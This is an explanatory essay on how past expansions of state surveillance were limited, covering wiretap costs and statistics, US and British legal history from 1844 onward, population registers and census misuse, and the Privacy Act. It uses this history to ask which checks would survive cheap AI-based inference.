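# How past expansions of state surveillance were checked, and what that implies for AI

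## How surveillance works and what can limit it

Surveillance is the systematic observation of people by a government or a company to learn what they do, whom they deal with or what they think. Its methods have changed with technology, from officials opening letters to police reading the location records of mobile phones. Each new method tends to increase an organization's *observational capacity*, meaning how many people it can watch, in how much detail, and how much it can learn from what it sees. A *check* is anything that limits surveillance in practice. Some checks are deliberate, such as a statute or a court ruling, while others are accidental, most obviously the cost of paying people to do the watching.

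The checks on past surveillance have become newly important because AI systems can now do much of the reading and listening that until recently required a person. The use of AI for surveillance drew wide public attention in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), after a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic reportedly sought to keep the US government from using its products for mass domestic surveillance. Checks that relied on human listeners being slow and expensive may now fail, while those that required a judge to sign an order may hold. Determining which checks still work requires examining each part of surveillance separately.

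### Four steps, and what they cost on a telephone

To watch someone, an organization collects data, stores it, draws conclusions from it and acts on them. The third step, *inference*, means working out from the data who a person is, whom they know or what they believe. A police wiretap involves all four steps, and American wiretaps are well documented because federal law requires judges and prosecutors to report them every year.

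A wiretap collects conversations by connecting to the line. The *Wiretap Report 2025*, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, puts the average cost of a tap at $92,963 and the average duration at 47 days, or roughly $2,000 a day. That figure covers both installing the tap and monitoring the conversations, so it combines the costs of collection and inference. Missing data and unusual cases can skew the average. Only 804 of the year's 1,735 authorized taps came with cost data, and according to U.S. Courts, one investigation in Suffolk, New York, raised the 2023 average to about $1.7 million before it fell to $80,730 in 2024.

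Storage costs next to nothing, and that changes how agencies behave. Villasenor (2011), in *Recording Everything*, forecast that authoritarian governments would soon be able to afford to record nearly everything anyone said or did within their borders. Kelly's *Government Surveillance* cites Villasenor's estimate that storing a year of an average person's phone calls, about 3.3 gigabytes, cost 17 cents and would cost 2 cents by 2015. When tape was scarce, Princeton CITP's *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping* points out, a government recorded a message only if somebody was likely to listen to it. Once storage is free and analysts' time is not, the cheapest policy is to record everything and sort through it later. The FBI had not reached that point in 2005, when the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up*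 found that the bureau was deleting some recordings nobody had reviewed, though none from counterterrorism cases.

Most of the labour in surveillance goes into inference, because somebody has to listen and most of what they hear is useless. According to the Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2005*, the average wiretap order that year caught the communications of 107 people, and only 22 percent of the intercepted communications were incriminating. Agencies can easily record more than they can listen to. A later inspector general's audit, summarized by the civil-liberties site Privacy SOS, found that the FBI had not listened to 1.2 million of the 4.8 million hours of foreign-language audio it had captured. At 2,000 working hours a year, 600 people would have needed a full year to listen to that backlog once. The FBI learns nothing from a recording that nobody has heard, but an agent can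 still play it years later, so the speakers are protected only as long as the FBI is short of listeners.

Encryption also separates collection from inference, because police can collect messages they can't read. Police encountered encryption in 525 of the wiretaps reported for 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them.

Action is what the organization does with its conclusion. The 2025 taps had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions by the end of that year. The $92,963 does not include the cost of the arresting officers, prosecutors and courtrooms.

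### A simple cost model

Let *c* be the cost of collecting data on one person, with storage folded in because it is so small. Let *i* be the cost of drawing conclusions about that person and *a* the cost of acting on them. Watching *N* people then costs

*N* × (*c* + *i* + *a*).

This formula is crude. It leaves out equipment that serves many cases at once, and *a* has to be an average over everyone under observation, most of whom never face an arrest or anything like it. But it does show that making one step cheaper helps only until the other steps make up most of the total cost.

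Suppose that *c* and *i* are $100 each and *a* is $10, so watching 1,000 people costs $210,000. If collection becomes a hundred times cheaper, the same money covers about 1,900 people, less than double. If inference also becomes a hundred times cheaper, it covers 17,500. The drop in collection costs is already familiar. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) found that satellite devices had made following a car hundreds of times cheaper, but it counted only the cost of acquiring the locations. It left out the cost of reviewing them, *i*, which is the cost AI affects.

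Live telephone monitoring illustrates how large *i* was when people did the work. Monitoring one line day and night takes 168 hours of listening a week, or 4.2 listeners working 40 hours each. Monitoring 10,000 lines would take 42,000 listeners, not counting translators or supervisors. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani estimated for an FBI agent, the listeners' wages would come to about $4.4 billion a year.

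That is an upper limit, since most lines are silent most of the time and a recorder can skip the silence. If each line carries an hour of talk a day, 1,750 listeners can cover the 10,000. A determined government can find that many listeners, but not the 17.5 million it would need for 100 million lines. Labour costs therefore protected most people from being listened to, but never the few thousand a state had picked out. In an opinion that Bankston and Soltani quote, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner similarly compared mass satellite tracking of cars to hiring another ten million police officers to tail every vehicle.

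### The kinds of check

Checks differ in which step they act on, and a check on one step can leave the others untouched.

| Check | How it works | Step it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | A judge must approve the surveillance before it begins | Collection; also inference, where agents need approval to search data they already hold |
| Limits on use | Rules restrict what an agency may keep, search, share or present in court | Storage, inference and action |
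| Separation of records | Agencies keep their files apart, so that no one can easily combine them | Inference |
| Oversight body | An inspector general, committee or commission examines what an agency has done | Any step, usually after the fact |
| Leak | An insider makes a secret program public | None directly; it sets other checks in motion |
| Supplier refusal | A company declines to hand over data, stops keeping it or withholds a tool | Collection, storage or inference |
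| Outright ban | A law forbids a practice altogether | Whichever step the law names, most simply collection |
| Expense | The organization cannot afford to go on | All four, and inference above all while people did the listening |

A wiretap order is a clear example of prior authorization. It lasts 30 days, after which the police must ask the judge for an extension. In 2025 judges granted 1,242 extensions, and the longest tap ran for 330 days, so the requirement slows the police down more often than it stops them. Prior authorization also doesn't control what happens to a recording once it exists. That takes limits on use, such as *minimization* rules, which restrict what intercepted material an agency may keep, search or share.

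A supplier's refusal can limit steps in surveillance that a judge's order does not. Google used to hold a database of its users' movements, which police searched under warrant thousands of times a year. The company has since moved that history onto users' own phones, so a warrant addressed to Google now yields nothing, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Google's change removed the stored data, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the government concerned inference, because the company wanted to restrict a tool for analysis. Either kind of refusal works only as long as the supplier keeps refusing and the agency cannot go to another supplier.

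Expense differs from the other limits on surveillance because nobody enacts it and nobody can go to court to enforce it, yet it may have limited surveillance the most. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2012 Supreme Court case that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". The legal scholar Harry Surden, whose work Bankston and Soltani build on, calls such barriers structural rights, meaning physical and technical difficulties that protect people much as a legal right would until a new technology removes them. Surden advises lawmakers to notice when that happens and replace the practical barrier with a legal one. The weakness of this advice is that the expense disappears as soon as the technology arrives, while the law meant to replace it needs a legislative majority or a test case, which takes time.

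### Warrants, searches and other people's records

The central legal text in the United States is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". To get a warrant, an officer must show *probable cause*, meaning a sound factual reason to expect evidence of a crime, and support it under oath. The warrant must also describe the particular place to search and the things to seize. This requirement rules out the *general warrant*, which lets officers search at will.

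None of this applies unless the police conduct a "search" in the legal sense. Officers search when they physically intrude on a protected place to obtain information, or when they violate an expectation of privacy that the person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. The second test grew out of a 1967 case about a listening device on a telephone booth. If a method of surveillance does neither, the Constitution does not require a warrant for it, however much the police learn.

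For decades, constitutional protection did not extend to customers' records held by companies. The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Miller* (1976) arose after federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey still in Georgia got a suspect's checks and statements from two banks, which did not tell him. The agents used subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents and need no judge's prior approval. The Court held that the customer had no constitutional ground for complaint, because the papers were the banks' own business records and a depositor "takes the risk" that a bank will pass on what it knows. Under this rule, called the *third-party doctrine*, people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company.

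Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to telephones. A woman in Baltimore had been robbed, and the robber kept calling her. Without a warrant, police asked the telephone company to attach a pen register, a device that records the numbers a customer dials, to a suspect's line. It showed a call to her number. The Court held that police needed no warrant because callers know that they convey the numbers to the company. The majority stressed that a pen register picks up no sound. Its reasoning rests on the difference between *content*, what people say, and *metadata*, data about a communication such as who called whom and when.

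The defendant in *Smith* also argued that a human operator could in theory remember every number, whereas the automatic equipment recorded only what the company programmed it to record, and the company did not usually keep records of local calls. The Court replied that the equipment was the modern counterpart of the operator and that automation made no constitutional difference. But automation makes surveillance much less laborious and expensive, which the doctrine does not take into account. Both cases concerned a single suspect, and the *Miller* majority noted that the subpoenas before it were narrow. Yet the same reasoning applies to every customer of every bank and telephone company, and only the labour of going through the records kept the government from examining them all.

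Congress and the Supreme Court have since narrowed the doctrine. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which EPIC's *Right to Financial Privacy Act* describes as a direct reaction to *Miller*, generally gives bank customers notice and a chance to object before a federal agency sees their records. The Stored Communications Act requires investigators to obtain anything from a subpoena to a warrant for data that communications companies hold, depending on the kind of data. In 2018 and again in June 2026, the Court ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location records from a company. The Court has not abolished the doctrine, and how far it still applies to other digital records is unsettled.

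### Practical obscurity

*Practical obscurity* is the protection people have when facts about them are public but take too much work to find and put together. An arrest record may be available to anyone who asks at a county courthouse, but a person who wants a stranger's whole history would have to visit every courthouse in the country.

The phrase comes from a 1989 Supreme Court case. A CBS reporter had asked the FBI, under the Freedom of Information Act, for the criminal record of Charles Medico, a Pennsylvania businessman whose company held defense contracts. The FBI refused, and the Court upheld the refusal. It saw a "vast difference" between scattered files that a diligent searcher might find and a computerized summary in one place. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), told federal agencies to apply the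 new standard whenever a requester argued that the information was already public somewhere.

So the Court recognized that compiling facts can harm people even when no single fact is secret, which the third-party doctrine does not account for. But the ruling restrains only the release of a compilation to outsiders, and the FBI kept its summary and went on using it. Davis (2001), in *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*, objects that the doctrine behind the ruling turns public documents into private ones merely because a computer has gathered them, and that courts have used it to shield the government from scrutiny. Davis also repeats a scenario from the freedom-of-information specialist Harry Hammitt, in which a news organization sends reporters to every courthouse, types up what they find and lawfully owns the same database that the FBI may not release. The cost of the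 reporters made this unlikely in 1989.

### Surveillance that nobody has discovered

Research on how surveillance was checked can cover only the surveillance that became known. Even the wiretap statistics have large gaps. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) excludes foreign-intelligence taps, taps to which one party to the call consented, and most pen registers. It also lacks prosecutors' data for 329 of the taps that judges reported in 2025.

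The gaps in the record probably make checks look stronger than they are. Most secret programs come to light through leaks, lawsuits or official inquiries, so the known cases are disproportionately those in which some check had already begun to work, and programs that were never exposed aren't counted as failures. Some successes are missing too, which makes checks look weaker by an unknown amount. When officials drop a plan because they expect a judge to refuse it or a newspaper to print it, the check has fully succeeded, but there is no episode to study.

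## Opened letters and tapped telephones, 1844 to 1968

The British surveillance scandal of 1844 became public only because its target, Giuseppe Mazzini, set traps for whoever was opening his mail. Mazzini was an Italian revolutionary exiled in London who wanted to end Austrian rule in northern Italy and unite the country as a republic. On 1 March 1844, after an approach from the Austrian ambassador, the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, signed a warrant for the Post Office to open Mazzini's letters. Clerks took them from the mailbags, copied them, resealed them and sent them on.

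Stone, in *Joseph Mazzini, English Writers, and the Post Office Espionage Scandal*, says that a friend of Mazzini's noticed two impressions on the seal of one letter. Mazzini then asked correspondents to enclose grains almost too small to see. He also found that someone had altered the time stamps to hide a two-hour delay. On 14 June Thomas Duncombe, a radical member of Parliament, presented a petition accusing the government of introducing "the spy system of foreign states", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Graham had cancelled the warrant eleven days earlier, but refused to say when he had signed it or whose letters he had read.

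Duncombe raised the matter again on 24 June, reporting that the Post Office had opened 60 to 70 letters from 25 to 30 people on that one warrant. A motion for an inquiry still failed, by 164 votes to 208 according to Hansard. On 2 July Duncombe told the Commons that information from the letters had reached the Austrian authorities, who had imprisoned between 56 and 60 Italians. That charge made an inquiry impossible to refuse, though historians disagree about how much the British information mattered, since Austria also had informers among the revolutionaries.

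Ministers accepted an inquiry on their own terms. Each house appointed a secret committee, and the government told the Commons committee to study the law and history of letter-opening but not the petitioners' case. In the House of Lords the Foreign Secretary, Lord Aberdeen, denied that anything from the letters had gone to a foreign power, although he had personally passed their substance to the ambassador. The historian F. B. Smith, whom Stone quotes, called the committees' two reports "mindless, evasive compilations". The reports did reveal a few facts. According to a newspaper report of a later debate, reproduced in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, a clerk had travelled from London to the manufacturing districts during the unrest of August 1842 with a warrant to open the letters of six leading agitators.

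The scandal nevertheless ended most of the practice. In 1844 the government closed the Secret Office, where postal clerks opened foreign and diplomatic mail, and the Deciphering Branch, whose codebreakers worked on mail in cipher. Warrants against political suspects became very rare for decades. But no statute required this restraint, and any later Home Secretary could reverse it by signing new warrants. Few people had ever had their letters opened anyway, because a clerk had to lift each seal, copy the text and close the letter again without a trace. The British posted about 76 million letters in 1839 and nearly 350 million in 1850, after the penny stamp arrived in 1840.

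### A power that no statute granted

Parliament did not define the power to open letters until 1985. The Post Office Act of 1710 had made it an offence for postal staff to open mail without a Secretary of State's warrant. This exception presupposed a power to issue such warrants but did not create one, and later Acts copied the exception. The committees of 1844 noticed the gap but declined to discuss it.

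A Committee of Privy Councillors (1957) under the judge Lord Birkett again reviewed the power to intercept communications, after the Home Secretary let a barristers' disciplinary body see transcripts of a lawyer's tapped calls. Some witnesses told it that the power belonged to the royal prerogative, the powers the common law leaves to the Crown. Others called it a separate common-law right to protect the realm. Critics cited a 1765 case in which Lord Camden struck down general warrants for seizing papers, even though ministers had long used them. "If it is law it will be found in our books," Camden had said, and no book mentioned a right to open letters. Defenders answered that a warrant against one named person was nothing like a general warrant. The committee concluded that the power had existed from the earliest times, whatever its origin, and was wide enough to cover telephones. It described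 the intrusion on ordinary citizens as "infinitesimal", but one member, Patrick Gordon Walker, partly dissented from that judgment.

Telephone tapping had begun with even less formality. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Malone v. The United Kingdom* (1984) recounts that until 1937 the police arranged taps with the head of the Post Office, which ran the telephones and believed that any telephone operator was free to listen. That year the Home Secretary and the Postmaster General decided, as a matter of policy, that taps should need a warrant too.

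James Malone, an antique dealer, exposed the weakness of this arrangement by accident. At his 1978 trial for handling stolen goods, a police officer's notebook was found to contain details of one of his telephone conversations, and the prosecution admitted the tap. Malone sued the police and lost. The judge found that tapping under a Home Secretary's warrant was not illegal, because nothing in English law forbade it, ministers told Parliament (Hansard, 1979). The judge added that only the European institutions could say whether the practice complied with the European Convention on Human Rights.

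The European court ruled for Malone in *Malone v The United Kingdom* in August 1984. The convention allows a state to interfere with private correspondence only "in accordance with the law", and the court held that this phrase also concerns the quality of the law. It found that English law did not make reasonably clear how much discretion the authorities had or how they were to use it. Parliament responded with the Interception of Communications Act 1985, which made unauthorized interception a crime, listed the purposes for which a minister could issue a warrant, and created a tribunal for complaints and a commissioner to review the system. Ministers still signed the warrants. Because the court had objected to the lack of clear rules, Britain could comply by writing the rules down, without opening fewer letters or tapping fewer telephones.

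### American mail and American cables

American courts gave letters constitutional protection a century before the British wrote their statute. In *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man jailed for mailing a lottery circular, but said that sealed letters in the mail were as secure from inspection as papers in the sender's home, so officials needed a warrant to open them. This protection did not cover the outside of the letter, which anyone handling it can see. The Court later decided *Smith v. Maryland* on the same distinction between content and metadata.

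Telegrams were less carefully protected. In 1919 the War and State departments set up the Cipher Bureau in New York under Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk, to break the codes of foreign governments. Censorship had supplied the government with cables during the war, but once it ended, no law required the companies to keep providing them, so officials persuaded Western Union and other carriers to supply copies secretly. During the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, Yardley's staff read Japan's instructions to its delegates, so the American negotiators knew the smallest fleet Japan would accept.

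Henry Stimson, who became Secretary of State in 1929, was appalled to learn of Yardley's codebreaking bureau and withdrew his department's money. The bureau closed that autumn. "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail," he explained in a memoir nearly twenty years later. Few checks on surveillance have worked so quickly, but this one depended on a single official who disliked the practice and controlled part of the budget. Within a year the Army had taken over the bureau's files and started a new codebreaking unit, and after 1945 the cable companies again supplied the government with telegrams.

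### Olmstead and the missing trespass

The Supreme Court first considered telephone tapping in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Roy Olmstead, a former Seattle police lieutenant, ran a large liquor-smuggling business during Prohibition. Federal agents tapped the lines of its office and of several homes for months, making the connections in the basement of the office building and in the streets outside the houses. They did not enter the suspects' property, but they broke a Washington state law that made wiretapping a crime.

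The Court held, by five votes to four, that the agents had not carried out a search. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned from the words of the Fourth Amendment, which protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects". The agents had only listened, without entering a house or taking any object. Taft wrote that someone who installs a telephone intends to project their voice to people outside, and that the wires beyond the house are no more part of it than the highway is. He considered sealed letters different because the government carries the mail and owes the sender protection. He added that Congress could pass a law to protect telephone calls.

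Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, saw no real difference between a sealed letter and a private telephone call. If anything, he thought the tap was worse, since it exposed everyone who called the suspect or whom the suspect called, on any subject. He wrote that the general warrants that had provoked the Fourth Amendment were "puny instruments of tyranny and oppression" compared with wiretapping. He also predicted that the government would one day be able to reproduce papers in court without taking them from the drawer, and argued that a rule tied to physical entry would protect less with every invention. The majority had the easier argument from the amendment's text, but Brandeis was right about the rule. Under it, agents could lawfully hold a listening device against an office wall in 1942, while in 1961 the Court ruled against the use of a microphone whose spike touched a heating duct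 on the suspect's side of the wall.

### A ban that stopped at the courtroom door

Congress seemed to take up Taft's invitation in section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, which provided that no unauthorized person "shall intercept any communication and divulge" its contents. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), another smuggling case, the Supreme Court held that "no person" included federal agents, so prosecutors could not use what the agents had overheard. When the case came back in 1939, the Court also excluded evidence that agents had found by following leads from the calls.

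The Justice Department then argued from the word "and" that interception was a crime only if someone also divulged the contents. It also argued that one official telling another did not count as divulging, because both belonged to the same government. Attorney General Robert Jackson stopped FBI wiretapping in March 1940. Two months later President Franklin Roosevelt authorized it again for suspected spies and subversives, but asked that such taps be kept to a minimum. Jackson's successors widened the permission.

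Section 605 therefore restricted only one step of surveillance. Agents could intercept calls and draw conclusions from them, but could not use the results in court. This was a serious obstacle for a prosecutor trying to convict a bootlegger. But an intelligence service that wanted to know what a political organization was planning did not need a trial, and the rule gave it a reason to avoid one, because a trial might expose the tap.

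### The reversal of 1967

Two Supreme Court decisions in 1967 moved the check on wiretapping from the trial to before the tap began. *Berger v. New York*, decided in June, concerned a state law that required a judge's order for eavesdropping. The Court struck it down because the order did not have to name a particular crime or describe the conversations the police sought. A single order could last two months, the police could renew it without showing fresh probable cause, and they could keep listening after they had heard what they needed. The law also did not require them to tell the target afterwards.

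In *Katz v. United States*, decided in December 1967, FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a Los Angeles telephone booth from which Charles Katz placed illegal bets. The Court held by seven votes to one that this was a search, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". The agents had recorded only Katz's side of a few short calls, but the Court still rejected the evidence because they had set those limits themselves, without a judge's approval in advance.

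Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, sees the law of telephone surveillance as part of a general pattern. The Supreme Court tightens protection when a new tool makes evidence much easier for the government to obtain, and loosens it when a tool favours criminals, to restore the earlier balance. Kerr adds that judges should usually wait until a technology has settled, since early rulings are likely to be wrong. *Olmstead* fits that advice poorly, because the telephone was half a century old in 1928 and the Court still chose a rule that it abandoned 39 years later. Kerr's theory describes fairly well where the Court ended up, but the adjustment came too late for the people whose lines the FBI had tapped in the meantime.

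### The Wiretap Act, step by step

Congress passed the Wiretap Act, formally Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act, in June 1968, and wrote it largely to fix the defects the Court had listed in *Berger*. A senior prosecutor must approve each application before it goes to a judge. The judge must find probable cause to believe that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime on the statute's list, that the tap will pick up conversations about that crime, and that the suspect's line is connected with it.

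The application must also show *necessity* by explaining why ordinary methods have failed, or why they would be unlikely to work or too dangerous. This requirement, which does not apply to ordinary search warrants, makes the wiretap close to a last resort.

The order lasts at most 30 days and expires sooner if the police obtain the evidence they sought. Each extension requires a new application reporting the results so far, but judges can grant any number of extensions. One narcotics tap in Queens, New York, ran for 683 days on 24 extensions, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024*.

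While the tap runs, agents must try to avoid intercepting irrelevant conversations, a duty called minimization. Traditionally, an agent listens to the start of a call, switches off if it is about something unrelated, such as a child's birthday, and checks back now and then. The Supreme Court weakened this duty in *Scott v. United States* (1978). Agents had recorded practically every call on a line for a month, though only 40 percent concerned drugs. The Court accepted this because many of the other calls were too short or too ambiguous for agents to judge their relevance in time.

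The judge must ensure that the people named in the order are notified within 90 days after the tap ends, unless there is good reason to delay. The judge can choose whether to have others whom the police overheard notified, so most of the people on the other end of the line may never find out. People whose calls the police intercepted unlawfully can sue and ask a court to exclude the evidence.

Finally, the U.S. Code requires prosecutors to report roughly how many people they overheard, how often the conversations were incriminating, and how much manpower each tap took. Most kinds of surveillance have no comparable public record, but the quality of these reports is uneven. The Markup's *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance Oversight* (2021) describes a study by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, that followed a complaint from Senator Ron Wyden.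 The center found that every county prosecutor might have "a unique interpretation" of what to report, as quoted in Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted wiretapping?*. The Suffolk taps that distorted the 2023 average had a reported cost of $4.5 billion, an implausible figure for any county.

Title III also had a large exception. It did not limit whatever power the president had to tap telephones for national security, and the Supreme Court did not require warrants in domestic security cases until 1972.

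### What kept the numbers low

Judges almost never refuse a wiretap. EPIC's *Title III Wiretap Orders* lists 70,069 orders and 42 denials from 1968 to 2017, or about one denial for every 1,700 approvals. This rate is consistent with judges signing whatever they receive, but also with prosecutors bringing only strong cases because they must show necessity and get a superior's approval. In the Act's first years, federal wiretapping depended heavily on who was Attorney General. Federal prosecutors obtained no orders in 1968, when Attorney General Ramsey Clark opposed using the new power. Under his successor, John Mitchell, they obtained 33 in 1969 and 285 in 1971.

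State and federal judges authorized a combined 864 taps in 1973 and 1,735 in 2025, of which 873 were federal. The number only doubled in half a century, even though nearly every adult began carrying a telephone in that time. Federal taps in 2025 cost an average of $98,716, and all taps an average of about $93,000. If the taps without cost data resembled the others, the year's total came to about $161 million. The United States could pay for ten times as many, but expense still limits taps case by case, because a police department pursuing a single drug dealer has to decide whether the case is worth $93,000 and several weeks of its detectives' time.

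Recent changes in the number of taps fit this explanation better than a legal one. Reported taps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, while Title III's requirements stayed essentially the same. The Drug Enforcement Administration told the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts that its drop from 1,157 taps in 2024 to 416 in 2025 followed the clearing of an old backlog. Homeland Security's investigators, whose taps fell from 133 to 23, cited government shutdowns, new priorities and the loss of staff. Encryption has probably also contributed, by making a tap less worth the money.

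Britain offers a rough comparison, since no judge or statute restricted interception there. Home Secretaries had 237 interception warrants in force at the end of 1958 and 308 at the end of 1978, according to figures before the European Court of Human Rights, while the number of telephones rose from about 7 million to 26 million. The need for a minister's personal signature held the total down, and so presumably did the cost of transcribers. These are the government's own figures, and State Research's *Telephone tapping* (1980) complained that they were the first in 23 years and left the real extent of tapping unclear. One warrant could also expose many people, as Mazzini's correspondents had discovered. Still, it seems that scarce labour and a senior official's attention can keep wiretapping rare without much help from the law. In the United States, the law also gave a say to someone outside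 the government's chain of command and allowed defendants to challenge the result.

The share of intercepted communications that are incriminating also seems to be falling. It fell from 33 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2004, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2004*. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, used the courts' tables to calculate a share of 13 percent for 2019. That figure is approximate, because Comparitech counted 4,655 orders where the courts had first reported 3,225. Zuckerman Spaeder notes that the average tap in 2020 caught just over 5,000 communications that were not incriminating, more than twice as many as in 2010.

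Text messages account for much of this, and they fit badly with a law designed for agents listening to calls. A single federal tap in Louisiana that ended in 2024 collected 2,084,741 messages in 59 days. At ten seconds a message, one person would need almost three years of full-time work to read them. Under Title III, that is one wiretap, requiring one showing of probable cause and necessity, the same as a tap on a line that rang twice a day. The law limits how many lines the police may tap, but how many messages they can make sense of on each line depends mostly on their budget.

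## Government records and the rules that keep them apart, 1890 to 2026

Most of what a government knows about ordinary people comes from forms they have filled in. Anyone who pays tax, claims a benefit or answers a census reports their address, income and often the names of relatives. For a long time, officials could use this information for little beyond its original purpose because it was kept on paper in separate offices.

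The 1890 US census recorded the whole population on cards that a machine could sort. Clerks punched one card for each of about 63 million people, and the position of each hole recorded a fact such as age, sex, race or birthplace. A machine designed by the engineer Herman Hollerith pressed pins onto each card. Where a pin passed through a hole, it closed an electrical circuit that advanced a counter and could open the right compartment of a sorting box. An office with paper files could look up a named person, but with punched cards it could also find everyone who shared a characteristic. The 1890 cards carried no names, but the method works equally well on cards that do.

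### Two wartime registers

The Netherlands completed a register of its whole population before Germany invaded in 1940. The country's chief statistician, H. W. Methorst, had promised in 1938 that the register would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and make local administration and social research easier. *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (Methorst and Lentz, 1936) had explained the card system in a German statistical journal.

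In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered Jews to register. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reports that J. L. Lentz, by then head of the population registration office, quickly adapted the general system into special registers of Jews and Gypsies. A wartime report, translated by the German history-teaching site Lernen aus der Geschichte, counted 139,787 Jews and 19,828 people of partly Jewish descent. City statisticians in Amsterdam drew a map of where Jews lived.

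About 73 percent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 percent of Jews in Belgium and 25 percent in France. The register's effect cannot be inferred from these figures alone, because the countries also differed in how the Germans ruled them and how local officials behaved. A comparison within the Netherlands is more informative. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. People who had already fled the Nazis may also have been quicker to hide, so the register probably explains only part of the difference.

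After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the register. This is a stronger safeguard than a rule about access, because no later government can search for information that nobody recorded. But officials who do not record ethnicity or religion find it harder to measure discrimination, and they cannot know in advance which facts will become dangerous. Seltzer and Anderson point out that regimes have also persecuted city dwellers and people who could read.

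American law protected the confidentiality of census answers, but within months of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau was helping the Army remove Japanese Americans from their homes. The bureau published its first special tables on people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack. It then gave the Army counts for small districts, sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removal, and supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The government interned about 120,000 people. None of these tables or maps contained a name, so the bureau could maintain that it had kept individual answers secret.

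Whether the Census Bureau had also handed over names remained in dispute for decades. Okamura, in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, told a federal commission that every census campaign since 1960 had advertised the bureau's supposed wartime refusal to release names. Seltzer and Anderson had no definitive evidence against the bureau in 2001, but in 2007 they produced documents that settled the dispute. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the bureau gave names and addresses to the Secret Service. The request came in August 1943, after a report that a man had talked of killing President Roosevelt. The Los Angeles Times (2007) found that the man was already in a mental hospital, but the Treasury Secretary still asked for the names of every Japanese American in Washington, and the bureau supplied 79.

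The two researchers told Fordham University that the disclosure broke no law, because the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 had suspended census confidentiality. The bureau had helped to lobby for that Act, which expired in 1947. The list of 79 names attracted the most attention, but the anonymous block counts did far more harm, because soldiers clearing a neighbourhood needed to know which streets to visit. Confidentiality rules that protect only individual answers do not cover such tables. In 2004 it emerged that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postal code.

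### The data center that Congress stopped

By 1965 American social scientists wanted the government's files in one place. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus 2013) reports that a committee under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles found 20 federal agencies holding more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. The committee proposed a national data center to preserve the data and open it to researchers. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, concluded that storing the files together would achieve little by itself, because researchers needed to link records across files.

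The prospect of linking records alarmed Congress. At hearings in 1966 the plan's supporters could not explain how their center would differ from one that compiled dossiers on individuals. Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey accepted that they wanted only statistics, but asked "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". Dunn wrote privately that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had started the fuss, and later called his neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight". The Bureau of the Budget scaled the plan back to a center that would hold only samples and summaries. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing even that until engineers had worked out how to protect privacy, and by 1970 the bureau had stopped work on it.

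Congress could stop the data center because its supporters had to ask for it in public, before it existed. But technical limits and expense were already helping to keep records apart. The Census Bureau told its advisers in January 1967 that most government statistical records could not be matched with the technology of the day, and that matching the rest would be very costly. Agencies kept their separate files, which continued to grow. A Senate survey found more than three billion records on individuals in federal agencies, and *Look* magazine warned in 1968 that agencies able to match one another's records would, in effect, have a data center. Bassney and Clemens (2023), in *When the State Chooses Not to See*, argue that the defeat left a vacuum, and agencies can now buy from data brokers some of the data the center would have held.

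### The Privacy Act and its largest exception

The dispute widened from one proposed computer to the rules for all computers that held personal records. In 1973 an advisory committee to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare published *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, which set out a code of fair information practices. Under this code, no organization should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the organization uses it, and to correct mistakes. They should also be able to stop an organization from using information they gave for one purpose for another without their consent. Organizations that keep personal data should make sure it is reliable and guard against its misuse.

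Congress wrote much of this code into the Privacy Act of 1974. Under the Act, a federal agency may not disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent. The broadest of the twelve exceptions is for a *routine use*, which the Act defines as one "compatible with" the purpose for which the agency collected the record.

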